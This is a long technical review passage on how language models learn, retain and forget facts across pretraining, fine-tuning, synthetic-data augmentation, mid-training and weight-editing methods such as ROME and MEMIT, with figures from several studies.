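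Learning can stop after a model has memorised a fact but before it can use the fact in reasoning, because the training loss drives little further change once recall is nearly perfect. If the model gives the right answer a probability *p*, a training step pushes up that answer's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. This factor is 0.8 when *p* is 0.2, but only 0.001 when *p* is 0.999. The loss covers only the practised question, so making the fact available in the middle layers as well would hardly reduce the loss.

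Dai and colleagues therefore added a term that stays large after recall is perfect:

loss = answer loss + λ × ‖*h*_middle − *h*_late‖² / ‖*h*_late‖²

Here *h*_middle and *h*_late are the representations of the question's entity halfway and three-quarters of the way through the model's layers, and λ sets the strength of the extra term. Training treats the late representation as fixed and pulls the middle one towards it. This is a form of self-distillation, with the model's later layer as the teacher. The method needs no chaining questions and no patching afterwards.

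Chaining accuracy rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen 2.5 3B and from 8.5% to 16.6% in the 1.5B model, while recall stayed at about 98% or higher. The gains were smaller in two Llama models, from 8.9% to 10.6% and from 13.2% to 15.7%. Applying the same term to the words just before the entity gave no gain, which suggests that location matters. But even the best model failed about four in five chaining questions. Either poor location causes only part of the problem, or using one fixed pair of layers is too crude a correction.

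Each fact in these experiments also appeared as just one question. The models may have failed because the training data did not contain the facts in any other form.

### One biography or five

The strongest evidence that data matter comes from models with no late-stage training on the facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. One was Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked at Meta. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half, whose facts it had seen only in the biographies.

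| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Models trained on one biography per person could predict the text almost perfectly but couldn't answer questions about it. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, did no better.

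Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's representations at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on only one version of each biography, the classifier couldn't read Anya's employer at her name, only at the word just before "Meta". The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding details, such as her date of birth and university, which are missing from a question that gives only her name. When the model had trained on five varied and shuffled versions, the classifier could read nearly every fact as soon as the name had appeared.

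These models had no earlier knowledge for the biographies to disturb, so facts can become isolated without interference with old facts or a late stage of training. This can happen whenever a fact always appears in the same context. The facts that people with amnesia learn by heavy repetition are isolated in a similar way.

The timing of the questions also mattered. When the training data included questions about half of the people from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though it had seen only one biography of each person. Training on several varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one. A pretrained language model has been trained on text about many well-documented people, so it may already tend to attach new facts to names.

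### What one sentence leaves out

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the sentence "The mayor of Velmora is Ida Kronholt" and nothing else. The model learns to predict her name after five particular words. If Velmora were a real town, a pretraining corpus would probably contain local news, council minutes and directories as well:

| Kind of text | Example | What the model practises |
|---|---|---|
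| Rewording | Velmora re-elected Ida Kronholt as mayor in May. | Getting from the town to the name without the original phrase |
| Reversal | Ida Kronholt is the mayor of Velmora. | Getting from the name to the town |
| Combination | The mayor of Velmora is a former vet. | Getting from the town to another fact about its mayor |
| Consequence | Kronholt will sign Velmora's budget on Friday. | Using what follows from holding the office |

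Training on the original sentence a hundred times provides none of this. After the first few passes the model predicts the name with near certainty, so later passes change it very little.

The developer could add a second sentence, "Ida Kronholt trained as a vet." The model would then have both facts it needs to work out what the mayor of Velmora trained as, but the chaining results suggest that it would often fail to combine them when answering directly. A corpus that mentions Velmora's mayor as a former vet states the conclusion, so the model does not have to infer it.

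Rewording a fact without changing the order of the names can help the model answer a question that names the town. It doesn't help with a question that names the mayor and asks for the town, as seen in the results for the celebrities with 30 wordings each. For that, some of the training text has to put the mayor's name before the town's.

### Generating the missing text

Small collections of documents rarely have this variety, so several groups have used a language model to generate it. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) started with 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each document, then write about how each pair or group of three is related, using the document as context. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the resulting 455 million tokens, with some general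 text mixed in.

After training on EntiGraph's synthetic text, the model's accuracy on 4,609 four-option questions, answered without the documents, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original documents alone made the model worse. As the volume of text grew, training on paraphrases of the documents helped much less than EntiGraph, so new connections between ideas helped more than new phrasing. The Llama model without this extra training scored 60.4% when passages retrieved from the documents were added to its input, so training on the synthetic text achieved about four-fifths of the gain from retrieval.

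*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, including McClelland, 2025) compares giving Gemini 1.5 Flash facts through fine-tuning with giving it the same facts in its input. The largest test resembles the hierarchy in Rumelhart's network and has 110 categories, described in 2,200 short documents. Nonsense words replace real ones so that the model can't rely on earlier knowledge.

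The fine-tuned model scored near zero on reversed statements about the invented celebrities, because it always picked names that had been answers in training. In-context learning, where the model had the whole dataset in its input, scored close to the maximum. The researchers then had a model rephrase and reverse each statement, and draw inferences with all the training documents in its input. Fine-tuning on this enlarged dataset raised the reversal score close to that of in-context learning.

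In the larger hierarchy, ordinary fine-tuning enabled some reversals without such help. If the documents state that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the second fact gives the model another way to link eagles to birds. New facts may therefore be less isolated when they belong to a connected body of knowledge, such as a company manual, than when they are separate quiz questions.

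But every method still struggled when the training documents stated only which larger category a new category belonged to, and the model had to infer the new category's other properties. Rumelhart's small network managed this for the sparrow with interleaved training. A language model evidently doesn't gain the same ability just by being larger.

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) used material closer to what developers want to add. They wrote 75 invented news items on mathematics, coding, scientific discoveries, records and world events, and five questions about the implications of each. One item defines the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) · *y*, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters answered the questions well when the news was in their input, but poorly after ordinary fine-tuning on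 it.

The researchers then had each model generate 1,024 training conversations per news item, in the form of paraphrases, written-out implications, or questions with reasoned answers. Paraphrases helped least, and questions with reasoned answers helped most. In this last method, which they call Self-QA, the model wrote the answers with the news in its input and was then trained on the questions and answers without the news. In the larger models, Self-QA came close to in-context learning for mathematics and coding but fell clearly short of it in the other subjects.

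The position of the news item in the training examples was crucial. When Park and colleagues put it before each question and answer, the model learned almost nothing, because it could already predict the answer from the news item, which left little error to learn from. Lampinen and colleagues likewise found that generated documents worked better when split into separate sentences. A textbook that defines a term and then applies it for ten pages may therefore be poor material for training a model to apply the term, however clear it is to a human reader.

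### Better storage or more memorised answers

Varied text could help the model store a fact in a form it can use to answer many questions, or it could state more of the answers in advance. The biographies are good evidence for better storage, because nothing in them resembled the test questions and the classifier showed that the model had linked the facts to the names.

For reversals and chains, more of the benefit may come from stating the answers. Yang and colleagues built a mathematical model of EntiGraph in which the language model makes no inferences at all. Suppose the documents relate A to B and B to C. A model trained on them memorises those two relations but not the one between A and C. Each synthetic text picks two items at random and, if a chain of relations connects them, states the relations between the first item and everything along the chain. The share of relations the model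 knows after *t* texts is then roughly

*p* + *C* × (1 − Σ μ(*k*)(1 − *a*_*k*)^*t*)

where *p* is the share in the original documents and *C* is the share that the texts can eventually add. Some relations turn up in the generated texts more often than others. The formula sorts them into groups, with μ(*k*) the fraction in group *k* and *a*_*k* the chance that one text supplies a given relation from that group. The curve rises quickly, slows as the common relations run out, and levels off. Its general shape closely fits the accuracy that the researchers measured. The real model could still be making inferences, but the results don't require it to.

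There is some evidence that training on synthetic text can also help a model combine facts from separate articles. After further training to follow instructions, the EntiGraph model could compare one author's articles on dentistry and on the film *Fight Club*, although no synthetic text had discussed two articles together. This is only one example, and the model could write out its comparison step by step.

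*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, by contrast, found that augmented training data did not help a model generalise to new knowledge structures. Training the model to reason before answering helped there too, especially with questions that needed several steps. Generated consequences therefore seem to help mainly with the knowledge they describe, while reasoning is a skill the model can apply to other facts.

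If developers have to state the conclusions in the training data, the amount of text they need grows faster than the number of facts. A document that mentions 50 people, places and ideas has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three to draw conclusions about. EntiGraph generated 350 synthetic tokens for every original token. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, so each further point of accuracy took more text than the last.

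Some remedies need less compute but are narrower. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train a model on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. This greatly improves the model's recall of facts in the reverse direction and only doubles the number of training tokens, but it doesn't add text stating what follows from a fact.

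Generated text can also contain errors, and the method can teach a model false claims as well as true ones, which is why researchers use it to implant false beliefs. Training on more text means more weight updates, which Dang and colleagues linked to greater forgetting, so developers who generate hundreds of versions of a new fact have even more reason to mix in old material.

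## The same data in pretraining and in fine-tuning

Allen-Zhu and Li's small models memorised biographies but couldn't use them, even though the models were trained on them from the start. Adding facts late therefore can't be the only reason models learn them poorly. To measure how much timing matters, researchers have trained models on the same text at different points in training.

### Mixing scarce data in from the start

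Developers with a small, specialised body of text, such as a company's legal filings, usually save it for fine-tuning. A March 2026 experiment tested whether they should. The researchers used three collections of about 300 million tokens each: music in symbolic notation, chemistry, and mathematical proofs. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. Some models trained only on general web text. For the others, one of the collections made up 0.1% to 5% of the text throughout pretraining. At 5%, a model trained on its whole collection about 33 times.

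The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the collection for as many passes as kept reducing its error on held-out text. This gave the models without early exposure every chance to catch up, but they didn't:

| Collection | Reduction in final error from early mixing | Saving in pretraining tokens for the same error | Share of the gap to a larger model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75-fold | 81% |
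| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56-fold | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40-fold | 23% |

The larger model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on the collection only in fine-tuning. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with early exposure outperformed it. Early mixing reduced prediction error by only 1% or 2%, but it raised scores on multiple-choice tests by as much as 6 percentage points in mathematics and 4 in music theory.

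Mixing chemistry data into pretraining also reduced forgetting. Before fine-tuning, models pretrained with and without this data predicted general text about equally well. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen the data in pretraining were better at both chemistry and general text, probably because they had less left to learn and so changed less.

Repetition also did less harm in pretraining. During fine-tuning, error on held-out text began to rise after about five passes through the music collection, as the models memorised it instead of learning from it. A model trained on the collection 33 times in pretraining overfitted less in fine-tuning than one trained on it for the first time. Adding general text to the fine-tuning data slowed the overfitting, but the models without early exposure still ended up well behind those with it.

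### When it pays to wait

Early mixing helped most when the general text contained little that resembled the new data. In an English-to-Japanese translation test, the advantage of early mixing grew from about 2% to 5% as ordinary Japanese text shrank from 10% of the pretraining mixture to 0.1%.

The best share depends on the length of pretraining. The researchers modelled the error on held-out text after *T* pretraining tokens as

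error = (*A* · *T*^(−*a*) + *C*) + *B* · *T*^*b*

The part in brackets is the error on the collection, which falls as the model learns. The last term is the gap between this error and the error on held-out text, which grows as the model memorises. A larger share speeds up both the learning and the memorising. For music, a 10% share was best in runs of under 30 billion tokens, while 2% was best beyond about 240 billion.

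Small collections are the main exception. With collections of 3 or 30 million tokens, the advantage of early mixing shrank in long runs and could become a disadvantage. Even a 0.1% share of a 200-billion-token run means 67 passes through a 3-million-token collection. For the 30-million-token collection, it was better to wait and mix in a 1% share during the last 20 billion tokens. That gives the same number of passes as a 0.1% share of the whole run, so starting early was no advantage in itself. The late mixture also beat saving the whole collection for fine-tuning, so mixing was still useful.

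The main experiment therefore compares two whole schedules, because the early-mixing models were trained on the data sooner, more often and always among other text. The researchers also measured how well models predicted specialised text, not whether they could recall or use a particular fact. Early mixing is expensive too. A small model trained this way becomes cheaper than a fine-tuned model three times its size only after about a trillion tokens of use. It also can't add information that appears after pretraining, such as next month's news.

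### Fewer active memory vectors

Even with the same data and the same mixture, a late model might learn worse because pretraining has changed the model itself. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, looked for such a change in the feed-forward layers. The output of one of these layers is a weighted sum:

output = *c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … + *c*ₘ*v*ₘ

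Each *v* is a memory vector, a list of trained weights, and each coefficient *c* depends on the input. A gradient step changes each memory vector in proportion to its coefficient, so the vectors the model uses most also change the most.

Knowledge entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its use of these vectors. Kim and colleagues averaged the absolute size of each coefficient over many tokens and divided it by the layer's total, which gives each vector a share *p*. A layer's entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, and the model's knowledge entropy is the sum over its layers. With natural logarithms, a layer that uses four vectors equally has an entropy of 1.39. If one vector accounts for 85% of the use and the others for 5% each, the entropy is 0.59.

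The researchers measured knowledge entropy in two sizes of OLMo, an open model whose developers released checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during pretraining). Knowledge entropy fell steadily throughout pretraining in both. They then trained checkpoints from different stages on 205,000 biomedical texts, along with 130 invented passages that each appeared ten times. The later the checkpoint, the less it learned about the invented subjects and the more its scores fell on six general tests. The earliest checkpoints were still poor at language, so those from about halfway through pretraining gave the best final results.

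Knowledge entropy correlated at 0.94 with learning and −0.96 with forgetting. Almost anything that changes steadily during pretraining would correlate with both, so an intervention gives better evidence. In the final checkpoint, Kim and colleagues scaled up the weights that set the coefficients of the least-used half of the memory vectors. The model then learned more and forgot less. When they instead made the model use those vectors even less, it learned less and forgot more. But the model with the scaled-up weights still did worse than a mid-pretraining checkpoint with similar entropy, so low entropy is probably only part of the problem.

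### Fragile weights after long pretraining

Long pretraining can also make a model easier to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about the same as one trained on half as much text.

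To find out why, the researchers pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions, and the same was true of fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Each model had finished its own learning-rate schedule, so the checkpoints did not differ only in how far their learning rates had fallen.

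The deep linear network that McClelland and colleagues used, which learns the strongest dimensions of its data first, gives one explanation. Learning a dimension of strength *s* removes *s*² from the error, but it also gives noise one more thing to disturb. If the network's layers have *d* units and the noise has size γ, the error after adding noise changes by

2*d*γ²*s* − *s*²

If 2*d*γ² is 0.5, learning a dimension of strength 1.4 lowers the error by 1.26, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. The network learns the weak dimensions last, so beyond some point further pretraining raises its error once anything disturbs its weights.

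A lower learning rate in fine-tuning delays this point, but the model can then learn too little of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Springer and colleagues didn't find the decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is at most about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so larger models may be less prone to the decline, or these may not have been trained for long enough to show it.

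### Gaining and losing facts during pretraining

Models also forget facts they learn during pretraining. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed OLMo's pretraining from several checkpoints and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability it assigned to the passage's facts jumped. The gain then faded as the model trained on other text, shrinking by about the same share each time the number of steps since the last exposure doubled.

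A model therefore accumulates knowledge of a fact only if the fact appears again before the last gain has disappeared. Well-known facts reappear often enough, but the model may never retain rare ones, however long pretraining lasts. When the researchers cut the number of texts in each batch from 2,048 to 128, gains vanished after far fewer tokens. This is a disadvantage for fine-tuning, which often uses small batches. Ten identical copies of a passage raised the probabilities more than ten rewordings did, but those gains faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two methods had about the same effect.

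Chang and colleagues also tested timing directly, with checkpoints taken after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. All three gained about the same amount from each exposure. The last one forgot identical passages more slowly, but the difference disappeared when all three were trained at the same constant learning rate.

This is hard to reconcile with the results on knowledge entropy, especially as Kim and colleagues used a version of the same invented passages. Chang and colleagues continued with the original pretraining mixture, while Kim and colleagues mainly switched to biomedical text, although they saw a similar trend with general web text. Kim and colleagues also tested checkpoints from the very end of pretraining, where the learning rate is lowest, so returning to a higher fixed rate was a bigger jump for the latest checkpoints. Neither difference clearly explains the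 conflict. A reasonable reading is that a late model can still take in a fact as easily as an early one, but a change of data or learning rate may harm it more.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and, every 1,000 steps, measured the probability it assigned to a set of invented facts. A control program inserted those facts more or less often to keep the probability near a rising target. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly without any examples to guide it. In the same run, the researchers added test questions with their answers to the training text. Four copies of a question raised scores at the end of training by only about one percentage point, compared with 19 points for 144 copies. By then, the model had lost much of its earlier gain from these questions.

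Repeating a fact too many times can reduce recall even when the copies are mixed with ordinary pretraining text. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, inserted 28,108 facts from the database Wikidata into pretraining text, using fixed sentence templates. Recall improved with repetition up to a point and then dropped, eventually below that of models that had never seen the inserted sentences. They fitted recall with *a* · *F*^*b* · e^(−*cF*), where *F* is the number of insertions per fact, which peaks at *F* = *b*/*c*. The peak came at fewer insertions for larger models and at more insertions for longer training runs.

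### From one population to another

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed a small model from its first training steps into fine-tuning, using constantly reworded biographies of invented people. The model learned in three phases. It first learned which answers were common, such as which universities appeared most often, then made no visible progress for a long time, and finally began to learn facts about individuals.

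During the pause, the model was learning to direct attention to the person's name. When the researchers gave a new model attention patterns copied from one that had passed this phase, the pause disappeared. A pretrained model already has such patterns, which should make new people easier to learn. In runs where the population changed at regular intervals, new people became easier to learn as training went on, so this model showed no sign of losing its ability to learn.

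Fine-tuning the model on new people, however, made its recall of the original ones collapse within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Training further on some of the original people caused no such loss. Adding them to the new data helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the collapse to the feed-forward layers, because the attention patterns hardly changed and a simple network with no attention behaved the same way. They also found that, as soon as the model had learned facts about some people, it began giving confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data. Fine-tuning must first undo these answers, and a confident error produces a larger gradient step than an uncertain one. Some of the lost facts may have been recoverable,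 as lost facts were in a similar experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

### Facts the model half knows

Fine-tuning works much better on facts that pretraining has already partly stored. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught Llama 3.1 8B the codes for 800 medical terms in a standard catalogue, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model for each code 50 times with random sampling. If at least one answer was right, they counted the code as latent knowledge, even if the model's most probable answer was wrong.

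The model learned codes with latent knowledge after 2.9 passes on average, compared with 11.4 for the rest. After 20 passes, it had learned 98.4% of the codes with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the others. Latent knowledge still predicted faster learning after the researchers controlled for how often the terms and codes appeared in the medical literature, since common terms might be easier to learn. In any one pass, the model was about 2.7 times as likely to learn a code with latent knowledge as a comparable code without it.

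The codes are arbitrary, so the model couldn't have worked them out from what else it knew and must have had a trace of each one. In the learning equation for deep linear networks, starting from a trace also makes learning faster. A dimension of strength 1 takes 3.4τ to reach 99% of full strength if it starts at 0.1, compared with 5.75τ if it starts at 0.001. Early mixing may work partly by leaving traces that fine-tuning can strengthen quickly. However, training on some facts did little to improve recall of others. In a second catalogue, after training on 400 codes, the model got right only 5.8% of the withheld codes it had previously got wrong.

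### Mid-training as a bridge

Mid-training is a compromise between mixing specialised data in from the start and saving it for fine-tuning. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) pretrained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, mixed in specialised data for the later part of the run, and then fine-tuned the models.

Across all the combinations, mid-training helped most when its data was closer in vocabulary to the fine-tuning data than ordinary web text was. In the largest model, mid-training on a mixture with 20% code cut the error after fine-tuning on Python from 2.17 to 1.89, while mixtures of mathematics, instructions or general knowledge made no difference. A mathematics mixture helped with mathematics problems and reduced forgetting of web text.

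Liu and colleagues give an upper limit on how much forgetting fine-tuning can cause:

forgetting ≤ −η Σ (*g*_old · *g*_new) + *L*η (*J*_start − *J*_best)

Here η is the learning rate, *g*_old and *g*_new are the gradients for the old and new data at each step, and *L* measures how sharply the error on old data can curve. The first term grows when the two gradients point in opposite directions, as they do when new facts interfere with old ones. The second grows with the gap between the model's starting error on the new data, *J*_start, and the lowest error it could reach. Mid-training narrows that gap. The weights that Springer and colleagues found fragile would have a larger *L*.

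Mid-training also did better than continued pretraining on specialised data alone. In a 160-million-parameter model, a 20% code mixture gave an error of 2.13 on Python after fine-tuning, compared with 2.22 with pure code and 2.31 with neither. Error on web text was 5.08 with the mixture, 5.37 with pure code and 5.25 with neither. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the mixture started much earlier in training than the pure code.

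A further experiment separately varied when code was introduced and what share of the data it made up. An 80% share gave the best results on code when introduced early, but did much worse than a 10% share when introduced after 105 billion of the 128 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had lost plasticity. But the learning rate was falling throughout training, so a model that started on code late also learned from it in smaller steps.

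### What changes along with the stage

Moving a fact from pretraining to fine-tuning changes at least six things, and most experiments change several of them together. Some come close to isolating one:

| What changes | Most informative comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaving | Liu and colleagues: 10% or 80% code from the same late starting point | The more diluted mixture works better |
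| Variety | Chang and colleagues: rewordings or identical copies | Identical copies fade faster |
| Repetition | Lv and colleagues: 10 to 10,000 insertions per fact | Recall rises, then falls |
| Learning rate | Chang and colleagues: scheduled or constant rate | The lower late rate explains the slower forgetting |
| Remaining plasticity | Springer and colleagues: equal disturbance after short or long pretraining | Longer pretraining means more damage |
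| Later training | Bordt and Pawelczyk: a few or many copies, followed by other text | The model largely forgets a few copies |

Facts introduced late in training have one advantage, which is that less text follows to erase them. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's run, the later their added marks appeared in the training text, the easier they were to detect in the final model. Some failures don't depend on the training stage. Sun and colleagues' surprising keywords spread in much the same way during fine-tuning and continued pretraining. The reverse concern, that values learned in pretraining may be hard to change later, belongs to alignment training.

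The evidence is strongest for interleaving and variety, which affect models at every stage of training. Small models seem to lose plasticity after very long pretraining, but Chang and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't inevitable. Even when developers can't control when a fact is added, they can choose what to mix with it and how many ways to word it.

### The argument from scale

Andrew Lampinen thinks interference now gets too much attention. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), he points out that language models go through pretraining, mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on very different data. If each stage catastrophically damaged what the model learned in the previous one, he argues, "these training pipelines simply would not work".

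Lampinen gives several reasons why they do work. Older research mostly trained small networks from scratch on a sequence of tasks. Larger networks interfere less, and pretrained ones forget less, with a benefit that grows with size. Much apparent forgetting is also recoverable. Standard practices such as mid-training and penalties for departing from the original model's outputs help too. Lampinen sees a larger problem in transfer, though he doesn't say that interference has gone away. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but a language model with vast experience can't necessarily learn a new field as efficiently or reliably as one would hope.

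*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), which Lampinen co-wrote, supports the point about size. It starts from a simple network with room for *N* features. The network keeps the features with the highest utility, which is how often a feature appears multiplied by how much it reduces the error. Suppose the common tasks have features with utilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01, and a rare task has one with a utility of 0.02. A network with room for three features keeps relearning the rare one and losing it again to the common tasks, while a network with room for four retains it.

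They then pretrained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and inserted an invented task, comparing pairs of tokens according to a hidden order. When examples of the task were rare, only the larger models learned it. In one test, 100 examples arrived every 100 batches, and the larger models kept more of what they had learned between those batches. They also measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the invented task. In the 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it averaged almost exactly zero, so ordinary text hardly disturbed the task.

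This is good evidence that size reduces interference, but the task may have been an easy case. It used random tokens in an arrangement never found in ordinary text, much like the random identifiers that did little harm in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. New facts about towns and people resemble old ones, and Kaplan and colleagues' larger models still forgot when they learned such facts. Kim and colleagues' later checkpoints learned less and forgot more at both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In the early-mixing experiment, the disadvantage of leaving music until fine-tuning grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, which had 3 billion parameters.

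The success of multi-stage training is also weaker evidence against serious interference than it seems. Developers use low learning rates, mixed data and penalties for changing the model's outputs, all of which are sensible precautions if interference is a serious danger. The later stages mostly teach skills and styles of answering, not thousands of arbitrary facts. A model can also lose many obscure facts without doing noticeably worse on general tests.

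Lampinen's case is stronger for transfer than for forgetting. Increasing model size from 1.5 billion parameters to 7 or 8 billion reduced forgetting by about a third in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. After a similar increase, Dai and colleagues' model still failed nearly nine in ten chaining questions.

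## Correcting facts by editing weights

Knowledge editing is meant to avoid the interference that fine-tuning causes. It calculates a change to a few chosen weights that stores the new fact and disturbs existing facts as little as possible. The best-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, date from 2022, and current methods build on their formulas.

### Finding a layer to edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

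1. In the clean run, they save the model's internal activity for every token at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the representation of "Space Needle", which usually stops the model from answering "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, they add noise again but put back part of the saved activity, then measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Across 1,000 facts that the model could recall, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the output of several consecutive feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name raised the probability by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers at the same token. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's full name.

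### A formula that cancels overlap

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats *W*, the second weight matrix of one such layer, as a key–value store, like the simple memory used earlier to explain interference. The key *k* is the activity pattern that enters the matrix when the model processes a subject's name. The value *v* = *Wk* is the output, which contains what the layer has stored about that subject.

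For an edit, the researchers compute a key *k*₁ for the subject and a value *v*₁ that leads to the new answer. They then look for a matrix *Ŵ* that turns *k*₁ into exactly *v*₁ and adds as little squared error as possible for all the old keys. The solution is

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ (*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁) / (*k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₁)

Λ is the gap between the new value and the current one, scaled so that the new key gives exactly *v*₁. *C* is the sum of *k kᵀ* over the old keys, which measures how strongly each entry is active and which entries are active together. Nobody can list every key from pretraining, so Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The change has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row.

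The purpose of *C*⁻¹ is clearest from what the edit does to another subject, with key *k*. The output for that subject changes by

(*v*₁ − *Wk*₁) × (*k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₁)

Multiplying by *C*⁻¹ shrinks the directions that many keys share and keeps the unusual ones. Without it, the fraction would just measure the overlap between the two keys.

Suppose each key has only two entries, and the keys are (1, 1) for the Eiffel Tower and (1, 0) for the Louvre. The first entry is strong in most keys and the second is weak, so *C* has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and, for simplicity, zeros elsewhere. Without *C*⁻¹, the Louvre would receive half of any change to the Eiffel Tower. With *C*⁻¹, the Eiffel Tower's key becomes (1/9, 1), and the Louvre receives only a tenth of the change. ROME is explicitly designed to cancel the overlap that makes fine-tuning harmful, but it minimises the total disturbance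 and doesn't protect any particular fact.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

One of Meng and colleagues' test edits moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. ROME makes an edit like this in three steps:

1. **Find the key.** Run short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" through the model, and average the activity at the last token of the name in layer 18.
2. **Find the value.** Adjust the layer's output for that token, in up to 20 gradient steps, until the model gives "Rome" a high probability as the tower's city. A penalty holds the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that it remains a tower. No weights change in this step.
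3. **Change the weights.** Apply the formula once. The whole edit takes about two seconds.

The edited model placed the Eiffel Tower "right across from St. Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy". For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the attention weights of a late layer on the same claim. That model also completed the original sentence with "Rome", but when they asked it what the Eiffel Tower is, the output described it as a symbol of France.

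Other edits introduced new errors. After an edit crediting Microsoft with the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL generated text describing the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. ROME also stores a fact in only one direction, so the reverse needs a separate edit.

### Ten thousand facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many facts. Their version, MEMIT, changes a layer's weights by

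Δ = *R K*₁ᵀ (*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

*K*₁ has one column for each new key, and *R* has one column for each gap between a new value and the current one. *C*₀ is the average of *k kᵀ* over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant (typically 15,000) that sets how heavily the old keys are weighted relative to the new ones. The term *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ accounts for overlap among the new facts, which keeps them from overwriting one another. For a single fact in a single layer, the change has the same direction as ROME's but is smaller, because MEMIT balances the new fact against the old ones instead of storing it exactly. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

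Both groups tested their edits on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements. They checked how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, in the original wording and in others. They also checked how often it still preferred the right answer for similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Paris:

| Model and method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred in other wordings | Right answer kept for similar subjects |
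|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| One edit by fine-tuning a layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| One edit by ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, before editing | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| 10,000 edits by fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| 10,000 edits by ROME, in sequence | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| 10,000 edits by MEMIT, all at once | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

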